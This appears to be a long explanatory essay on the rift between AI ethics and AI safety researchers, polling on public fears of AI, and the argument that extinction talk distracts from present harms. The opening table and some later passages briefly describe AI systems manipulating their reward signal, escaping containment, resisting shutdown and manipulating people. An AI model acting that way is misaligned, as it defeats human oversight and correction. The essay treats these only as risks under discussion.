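| Verification (does the system meet its specification?) | Proving that the software of a driverless car meets its formal requirements | Proving that a system stays safe after it has modified itself many times |
| Validity (was the specification right?) | A robot vacuum cleaner, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, dumps its dirt and cleans it up again | A very capable system manipulates the reward signal that is supposed to train it |
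| Security | Attackers exploit bugs in the software | A system with harmful goals tries to get out of its "container" |
| Control (can people correct a mistake?) | Handing control of a car from the software to a driver | A system resists being shut down because that would prevent it from finishing its task |

Russell and colleagues also used the phrase "meaningful human control" in both halves of their paper. They wrote that a modest investment in the long-term problems was worthwhile if the chance of building artificial general intelligence was not negligible, though they did not argue that the problems were likely. They compared the investment to insuring a house that will probably never burn down.

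The agenda for "beneficial" AI mentioned race, class and gender only when discussing who might lose income to automation. It had no item on scoring systems that discriminate, although Bostrom and Yudkowsky had started with such a system. This omission became important later. Researchers who studied discrimination could reasonably feel that the agenda had left out their subject.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had no such complaint. In *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the inclusion of weapons in the agenda. It also reported that Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, mostly for AI researchers and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and ethics.

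In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute released a second letter, the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, at a conference in Buenos Aires. Its signatories wrote that weapons able to choose their own targets were feasible within years. Because such weapons need no rare materials, the signatories feared the weapons would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikovs and reach terrorists and dictators. They asked for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, partly because they feared a public backlash against AI research as a whole.

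The Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with human extinction, published the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, although it does not mention superintelligence. A copy from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lists 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers. At least on weapons, people who feared a future AI were also drawing public attention to a present danger.

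### The objections of 2015 and 2016

Some AI researchers thought the long-term worries were premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then leading AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Etzioni published a reply to Bostrom that included a survey of experts. These researchers objected to the forecasts, and someone could agree with them without caring about discrimination or weapons.

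Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made a different objection in a June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, she wrote, but this "hand-wringing" distracted from systems that might already be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. A month earlier, the news organisation ProPublica had reported that software used to predict reoffending in Florida wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones.

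In her closing lines, which Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford also observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom an "artificially intelligent apex predator" might be the biggest threat. People who already faced bias had other threats to deal with. Her point helps explain why someone might overlook present harms, but it does not bear on whether superintelligence is possible.

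In October she repeated the charge with the law professor Ryan Calo, in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016). The White House had just published a report on the future of AI, based partly on four workshops that the two had helped to organise. They argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Hospitals and courts were using autonomous systems, they wrote, but there were no agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects on people. They wanted researchers from many disciplines to study those effects. They gave more evidence that methods were missing than that researchers were being distracted.

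By 2018 the disagreement was familiar enough that Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute gave the sides names. "Presentists" wanted attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists" wanted it to go to AI that could later transform the world, though he warned that some experts held both views. Baum based his descriptions on reading and on conversations with both factions, so they are more useful as testimony from the time than as a measurement.

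In Baum's account, some of the futurists had always wanted to build a machine with general intelligence. The others began with the ethical view that future lives matter as much as present ones, then looked for whatever could affect the most lives. Baum noticed that this view rests on the same principle of equality that leads other people to oppose racial bias. Yet someone who holds this view could neglect bias today if its effects on the distant future seemed small.

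The presentists were just as mixed. Most were engineers who found speculation untestable and feared another cycle of hype and disappointment. Baum wrote that many of them regarded the social effects of AI as somebody else's job, whereas Crawford thought those effects were what mattered. She and Ng were on the same side of Baum's division only because neither wanted to discuss superintelligence. This is partly why Baum, who hoped to reconcile the factions, preferred to divide researchers by whether they cared about the social effects of AI.

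### Separate conferences, money and words

By then, the people who studied present harms were building institutions of their own. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning began in 2014 alongside a large AI conference. It led to a full conference in 2018, now called FAccT. Crawford presented work at the 2016 workshop and wrote the first AI Now report that year with Meredith Whittaker and others. In 2017, Crawford and Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University to study the social effects of AI.

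In June 2016, the month of Crawford's op-ed, safety researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which concerned accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. The paper mentioned privacy and fairness as separate problems that deserved work elsewhere. This was a sensible way to limit its scope, but people who entered the field by reading it learned to see fairness as another field's subject.

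Donors tended to support one side or the other. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, largely to reduce risks from advanced AI. That year the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and others started a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Companies paid researchers in both fields, so neither field could claim to be independent of the industry.

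The two groups also described similar failures in different words. Suppose a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions, and the program scores women lower because the company used to hire mostly men. An ethics researcher would call this discrimination and ask why the company had used the program and who could appeal. A safety researcher might say that the company had given the program the wrong objective, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did. Both descriptions are correct, but the two researchers would present their papers at different conferences.

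A dispute at Google made relations worse. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru left the company after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), describes language models as programs that string words together by probability without understanding them, and warns about bias, energy use and text that misleads readers.

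Outsiders could still miss the division. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted that he had recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts this remark, which Häggström considers a joke that exaggerates. He expected to find both sides telling each other to be quiet, but the demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He acknowledges that his own work is mostly on safety, and people in a field that receives more publicity have less reason to ask for silence.

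### The letters of 2023

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought the argument to a much larger audience. In a letter dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed the letter, along with more than 30,000 others.

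The pause letter covered more than extinction. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether people should build minds that might replace them. They also wanted independent audits, liability for harm that AI causes, and marks to distinguish real from synthetic media. They cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in their first footnote but did not mention racial bias or the people whose labour and writing had gone into the models.

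On 31 March, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied that they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including marking synthetic media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the harms of AI come from the actions of the people and companies that deploy it, and listed worker exploitation, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and make them responsible for the results.

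The reply to the pause letter accused its signatories of addressing none of the ongoing harms. This accusation goes too far, since the letter discussed propaganda and legal liability, though mostly as problems to prepare for. The reply's stronger complaint was that talk of "powerful digital minds", as the signatories put it, shifts responsibility away from companies.

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger of AI. He thought the replacement of humans by a more intelligent AI was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he said, in a remark quoted by Häggström, that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

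The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May. In a brief introduction, the centre acknowledged "a broad spectrum" of urgent risks from AI, but it left present harms out of the sentence. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote the same day that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks also needed attention and that societies could manage several risks at once. Newspapers mostly printed only the sentence. The executives who signed the statement, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, did not commit themselves to any particular action, whereas the pause letter had included a demand for one.

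Nature responded on 27 June with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They said such talk also lets company executives dominate the discussion at the expense of people who study or suffer the existing harms. They wanted regulators to deal with biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation. Their case depended mainly on the effects of talking about extinction, since they did not try to show that it was impossible.

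### The Bletchley summit

The British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It limited the agenda mainly to two dangers from "frontier" AI, the most capable general models: misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and loss of control. Officials said that bias, misinformation and job losses also mattered but that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with them. In a speech a week before the summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction, though he told people not to lose sleep over the risk.

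On 25 October the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter asking for three American policies to address current and future harms. The letter attracted much less notice than the call for a pause.

More than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak on 30 October to object to his agenda for the summit. The Trades Union Congress, which represents British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it was a closed event preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that millions of people were already being harmed, for example when an algorithm fired them or a lender's software judged them by their postcode. They asked for affected communities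 and workers to have a say, and wrote little about whether the remote risks were real.

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, covered more than the summit's agenda. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, and also said that fairness, bias, privacy and human rights needed attention. On the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris said in a speech at the US embassy in London that a full range of AI risks required action. If an elderly man lost his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, was that not existential for him?

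## What the public fears about AI

Pollsters have asked the public about many of the dangers described in the 2023 letters. By autumn 2026, most Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and most also expected it to eliminate jobs. The wording of poll questions strongly affects how large each fear appears and which ranks higher.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real systems. In this national poll, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. Another 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans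 Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.

The pollsters also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. Fifty-two per cent said people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent said autonomous AI agents harming humanity. This does not show that the public cares more about present harms than future ones, since misuse and loss of control could each happen now or later.

Fifty-three per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 per cent expected more good than harm. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) put the figure for harm at 55 per cent in March, among 1,397 adults. The two-point difference is within the margin of error, whereas the figure had risen 11 points in the year before March. Americans had therefore become more pessimistic about AI in daily life before the summer's resignations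 and hacking reports, which did little to change their answer.

Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, asking about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, 20 per cent saw a serious risk, 26 per cent a moderate risk, 15 per cent a very small one and 7 per cent none. Another 15 per cent did not know.

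The remaining 17 per cent chose the most alarming answer, and news outlets disagree about what it meant. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes them as almost certain that AI could wipe everyone out, while The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes them as believing that it almost certainly will. A person can believe the first without believing the second. Landymore also reports that only 26 per cent of respondents thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

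CBS News and the polling company YouGov questioned 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. The Quinnipiac University Poll found the same order when it made people choose between the two fears.

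Poll results seem to differ more on what to do. Very few people in the CBS News poll wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to compete with China. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent favoured a pause and 31 per cent favoured carrying on. Much of the difference probably comes from the options offered. People who wanted AI to slow down could choose that answer in the Quinnipiac poll, but had to choose between pausing and continuing in Politico's. Stopping until safety can be evaluated is also a much smaller step than stopping permanently.

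In October, The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, though respondents did not have to choose between the two.

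### How wording changes the size of the fear

Some polls make human extinction from AI look like a minor public worry. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war was chosen by 55 per cent, climate change by 34 per cent, a pandemic by 26 per cent, a meteor or asteroid by 22 per cent, and robots or AI by 16 per cent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the American magazine The Argument, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two most important issues.

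| Poll | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Which two issues matter most to you? | 6% named AI |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction? | 16% chose robots or AI |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% said moderate or higher |
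| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% were concerned |

The events of 2026 may explain part of the difference between the YouGov result and the later ones, but not the gap between 27 and 6 per cent, because the same voters answered both questions in the same week.

Prompting has a large effect on how many people say they fear AI. When researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without giving them a list, about 9 per cent mentioned AI. Yet when YouGov asked 1,287 adults in the United Kingdom directly, 75 per cent said they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. A direct question brings the danger to mind, and saying that one is concerned takes no effort. Without a prompt, people name the dangers that come to mind, but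 they may leave out a sincere worry that they rarely think about.

A person can also worry about many things but worry most about only one. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 per cent worried about human survival and 52 per cent worried more about human misuse. These figures add up to 125 per cent, so at least a quarter of respondents must have given both answers, and a headline about either figure alone would misrepresent them.

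Asking people how concerned they are also doesn't separate likelihood from severity. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent may be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent may say they are not concerned because they can do nothing about it. An earlier YouGov survey asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and the order differed somewhat between ratings of concern and ratings of likelihood. Seventy per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity, 62 per cent said the same of an act of God, and 44 per cent said so of AI, which ranked above only a few threats, such as an alien invasion.

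The answers a poll offers can affect its results as much as the question does. Gallup (2026) found that 39 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 53 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll. But Gallup also offered the answer that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 per cent chose. The questions differed too, with Quinnipiac asking about people's own daily lives and Gallup about AI in general.

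The Russian firm Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults in an online poll from 3 to 6 November 2026 whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18 per cent considered the fears definitely justified, 41 per cent considered them probably justified and 31 per cent thought they were exaggerated. Someone could consider other people's fears justified without feeling afraid, so the Russian result is hard to compare with the British one.

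### Extinction against jobs, misuse and privacy

In Quinnipiac's polls, about as many people were concerned about human survival in September (73 per cent) as had expected AI to reduce job opportunities in March (70 per cent). In a YouGov survey about technology in general, extinction was a much less common concern than privacy, misinformation or government surveillance. There, 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, compared with 83 per cent for its effect on personal privacy, 84 per cent for misinformation and 76 per cent for government surveillance.

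YouGov found less concern than Quinnipiac, even though it asked about any technology, including nuclear weapons. Its question was about a technology that *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac's was about AI that *could potentially threaten* human survival. Quinnipiac's wording is easier to agree with because a threat may never cause any deaths. The surveys also took place at different times, and the events of the summer may have contributed to the difference. Still, a campaigner could use one poll to show that extinction is a leading public worry and the other to show that it comes far behind privacy.

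For its yearly ranking of what Americans fear, Chapman University in California surveyed 1,221 adults online from 7 to 21 April 2026. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, 51.9 per cent were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process. That fear ranked third, after corrupt officials (61.1 per cent) and a world war (58 per cent). AI hurting the economy came seventh, at 49.7 per cent. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI replacing people at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25.

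The Chapman result made news because AI had entered the top ten for the first time. But Gazzetta reports that the researchers had not asked specifically about AI before, so the ranking cannot show that these fears have grown. The wording may also have raised AI's rank, since people who already worry about corruption may be quick to fear anything that harms politics.

Fear of job losses is widespread in nearly every poll, but people worry more about the country's jobs than about their own. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, and 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 Americans in the spring, 64 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 36 per cent of those in work were concerned that it would eliminate their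 own job or reduce their hours or pay. In the United Kingdom, seven in ten people worried about the economic effects of AI in May 2026, and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026).

Some of this fear is about machines already on the road. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told reporters he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he imagined running day and night on the interstate. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he did not know where AI would lead. He said he could not control it, which may be why he worried more about his job.

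The public also doubts how well these machines work. In YouGov's spring survey, 54 per cent thought AI drove worse than professional drivers, and 14 per cent thought it drove better. Waymo's crash record suggests that this is too pessimistic for its own cars in the cities where they operate, although that record is usually compared with that of ordinary drivers. Only 23 per cent of respondents trusted AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions.

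People also raise misuse without being prompted. In open-ended interviews by YouGov, 32 per cent of UK participants mentioned misuse and online harms such as scams and deepfakes, compared with 26 per cent who mentioned ethics and fairness.

### Long-run trends

Few surveys have asked the same question about AI for long enough to show a trend, as Our World in Data notes. For one of the earliest long-run measurements, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) had online workers rate paragraphs that mentioned AI in New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. Coverage increased sharply after 2009 and remained more optimistic than pessimistic, but fears of losing control of AI and concerns about ethics and work became more common toward the end of that period. The study measured what journalists wrote, which may differ from what their readers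 thought.

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 41 per cent supported the development of AI and 22 per cent opposed it. Twelve per cent thought that machines able to do almost all economically relevant work better than people would be extremely bad, possibly leading to human extinction. Respondents also rated 13 problems by how likely they were and how important it was to manage them. Surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy came near the top. The public was therefore already concerned about present harms before ChatGPT.

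In 2016, 5 per cent of Britons chose robots or AI as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction, according to YouGov (2023). The share jumped ten points in 2023, the year of the one-sentence statement on extinction.

The best American trend data come from a question about how concerned people are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46 per cent of the 20,810 adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned. That November, the figure was 43 per cent of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Concern then rose again among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports an increase from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the figure for conservatives barely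 changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

Concern about everyday harm followed a similar path to fear of extinction, falling and then rising again. In the Gallup series, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. This is weak evidence that fear of extinction is not displacing concern about everyday harm, since one would then expect one to fall as the other rose. The evidence is weak because news about AI may have pushed both up and down.

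Pew Research Center has tracked how Americans feel more broadly about the growing use of AI in daily life. In June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited had been 37 per cent in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came between 2021 and 2023.

### Who worries most

Young Americans have become at least as worried about AI as older ones. Fifty-five per cent of adults under 30 told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group. In Gallup research reported by Semafor, nearly half of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39 per cent of all adults. Twenty-one per cent of people under 30 chose AI from the list of likely causes of extinction, compared with 11 per cent of those aged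 65 or over.

In Russia, unlike in the United States, fear of AI rises with age. Komsomolskaya Pravda reports that 49 per cent of Russians aged 18 to 29 considered fears of losing control justified, and that the share rose with each age group to 68 per cent among people over 60. Being young does not by itself make people fear AI. Young Americans may be reacting partly to the job market, since 73 per cent of those under 30 told Pew that they expected fewer jobs.

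Americans' views on the risks of AI divide by party more on some questions than on others. In the Economist's poll of 18 to 21 September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with about 60 per cent of Trump voters. CBS News reported that views did not closely follow party or age.

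More Republicans (18 per cent) than Democrats (12 per cent) chose AI from the extinction list, which reverses the usual order. But respondents had only three choices, and 56 per cent of Democrats used one on climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans. That left Democrats with fewer choices for other threats, so the result does not mean that Republicans were more afraid of AI.

Americans may also have split by party over AI only recently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania described a striking lack of polarisation on AI in early 2026. By October, about three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. President Trump had by then rejected calls to slow it down, and Republicans may have been following his lead.

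Surveys conflict on whether people who use AI are more afraid of it. In the earlier YouGov survey of nine threats, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37 per cent of people who never used them. In Chapman's 2026 survey, 46 per cent of weekly users were afraid that AI would harm politics, against 55 per cent of people who never used it. The two surveys covered different dangers, and the kind of person who uses AI has probably changed too, because early users were more likely to have followed the debate about its risks. Neither result shows that using AI changes how afraid people are.

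Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies decision-making, compared 16 worries about AI and found that age, political party and other demographic traits accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation in how concerned people were. Women and more spiritual people worried slightly more.

### Whether fear of extinction goes with fear of present harms

Most published polls report how many people have each fear but not how many have both, though the minimum can sometimes be calculated. In the YouGov survey on technology, 41 per cent of respondents were concerned about human extinction and 83 per cent about privacy, so at least 24 per cent must have been concerned about both. That is more than half of those who feared extinction. But the minimum does not show whether people with one fear are more likely to have the other, and those who feared extinction may still have been less likely than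 other respondents to worry about privacy.

CBS News found that people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. General distrust of AI could explain this, since someone who distrusts the technology may expect it to cause many kinds of harm.

Jain's figures show that expecting AI to cause extinction has little effect on what people want politicians to deal with. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues, leaving only about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and did rank AI that highly. So about 7 per cent of the people who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else, and with rounding the true difference could be close to zero. Fear of extinction had evidently not taken over these voters' political concerns, but only an experiment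 such as Hoes and Gilardi's could show whether it made them care less about bias or surveillance.

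## The view that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some of the AI industry's best-known critics are sure that talk of extinction does damage. They say it draws effort away from harms that AI already causes, hides who is responsible for those harms, and helps the companies that build the systems. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal, and polls on how many people fear extinction cannot show whether talking about it does damage.

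### The critics

Timnit Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for her work on the harms of AI and the hype about it. On 1 October, two days after AI executives signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House, the American news programme Democracy Now! broadcast an interview with her. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but were marketing theirs as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She said they were also lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. A company that can expect lawsuits over a faulty product may instead get a say in writing the rules if it claims to be guarding humanity from a dangerous one.

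Gebru also told CNN that debate about AI keeps moving towards hypothetical autonomous machines and rivalry between countries. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* summarises her view that this leaves less attention for algorithmic discrimination, decisions nobody can inspect, and the power of a few large companies. The linguist Emily Bender, her co-author on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, told the BBC that the companies' message was "look over here", away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the remark.

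Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, objects to how people decide which threats count. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI systems already threaten or harm low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. In her view, acting only when a danger also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the earlier victims did not matter.

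In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, a podcast interview (Duran, 2026), Gebru recalls asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, whereas AI could. Whittaker thinks that this way of ranking dangers neglects people whom AI is already hurting. Her objection is about fairness and would hold even if extinction were fairly likely, although an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people she is defending.

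The British science writer Philip Ball made the case at greater length after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) bases its call for urgent legislation on fraud, sexual images of children, breaches of copyright and deepfakes that undermine democracy. Ball cites a warning from Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for such dangers, intentionally or not. In a longer essay for Prospect in October, Ball quotes Stilgoe's fear that if governments write rules for a "future fantasy", they will "give up on the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

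Ball thinks that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger were sincere, and he blames journalists for not questioning them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might end humanity, he pointed to the recent hacking by OpenAI's agents, which anyone who read the news already knew about. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his figure of more than 10 per cent. This is a fair complaint, since an engineer's estimate is not a measurement. But critics have not calculated their numbers either. The Noema essay calls extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and gives reasons, but neither those reasons nor Hubinger's are enough to calculate a probability.

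### The argument in numbered premises

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics usually make the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, and that few academics had set it out properly. They reconstructed it from several of these sources and did not attribute the whole argument to any one person. In slightly simpler words, the argument is as follows.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
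   - (a) it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - (b) technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - (d) political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist later.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
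3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Each part of premise 1 is an empirical claim that an effect exists and that talk of extinction causes it. Executives do have a large say in AI policy, for example, but Swoboda and colleagues think the executives' money and existing power explain that better than anything they have said about extinction. Read strictly, premise 1 is false if even one of the four effects is missing. A more generous reader could accept that any one of them would cause some of the damage.

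Premise 2 is partly empirical too, because it assumes that time, money and attention spent on one kind of risk would otherwise have gone to the other. Noema gives the best short defence of that assumption. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics cannot study everything, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to settle on a few subjects. Few people object that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, because spending more would take money from more pressing work.

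Noema also gives an example of a safety rule that could do harm directly. A law against releasing AI models for anyone to download might make sense to someone who fears a system that escapes human control, but it might also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. This conflict would remain even if lawmakers had unlimited time.

Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument largely unsupported, although they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, the money a company spends on removing prejudiced text from its training data might do nothing to keep a far more capable system under control. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so a critic could question his interests as well. His employer doesn't affect whether the argument's premises are true, and researchers have since tested some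 of them against surveys, news coverage, grants and laws.

Even if talk of extinction distracts from present harms, it does not follow that people should talk about it less. A fire alarm distracts people from their work, but the distraction is justified if there is a fire. Critics must also show that extinction is too unlikely to justify the distraction. Noema argues that a superintelligent system would depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials until somebody had automated mines, power stations, factories and shipping, and that people could stop at any of those stages. Swoboda and colleagues answer that such a system could probably get what it needed by manipulating people, so the stages after its creation would offer little protection. They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build it.

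The Noema essay is more moderate than most summaries of the distraction argument. It supports continuing some research on extinction, partly because work on detecting manipulative AI would be useful soon. It objects only to making extinction risk a global priority, as the one-sentence statement of 2023 proposed. Someone could hold that position without thinking that every warning about extinction does harm.

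The journalist Kelsey Piper has remarked that the harms said to be neglected have changed over time. In 2016 Kate Crawford was mostly concerned with biased software. By 2023 the "Stochastic Parrots" authors were writing about exploited workers and the taking of data, and in 2026 Ball's list in Prospect included energy-hungry data centres and floods of low-quality AI content. AI itself changed a great deal in those ten years, and nobody could have complained about chatbots' data centres before chatbots were popular, so the changes don't necessarily mean that some critics disliked talk of extinction first and looked for neglected harms afterwards. Discrimination has also stayed on the list throughout.

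### Responsibility

Some critics would object to warnings of extinction even if the warnings drew no attention away from present harms. They think that describing the machine as the danger obscures the role of the people who build and use it.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio made this argument in *AI Anxiety* (2017), after the warnings by Musk and Stephen Hawking. They traced mistaken fear of AI to three sources. One is "sociotechnical blindness", their term for the habit of looking only at the program and not at the people around it. A program that approves loans does nothing until a bank buys it, connects it to customers' records and decides to act on its output. A description that leaves out the bank makes the program seem to act alone.

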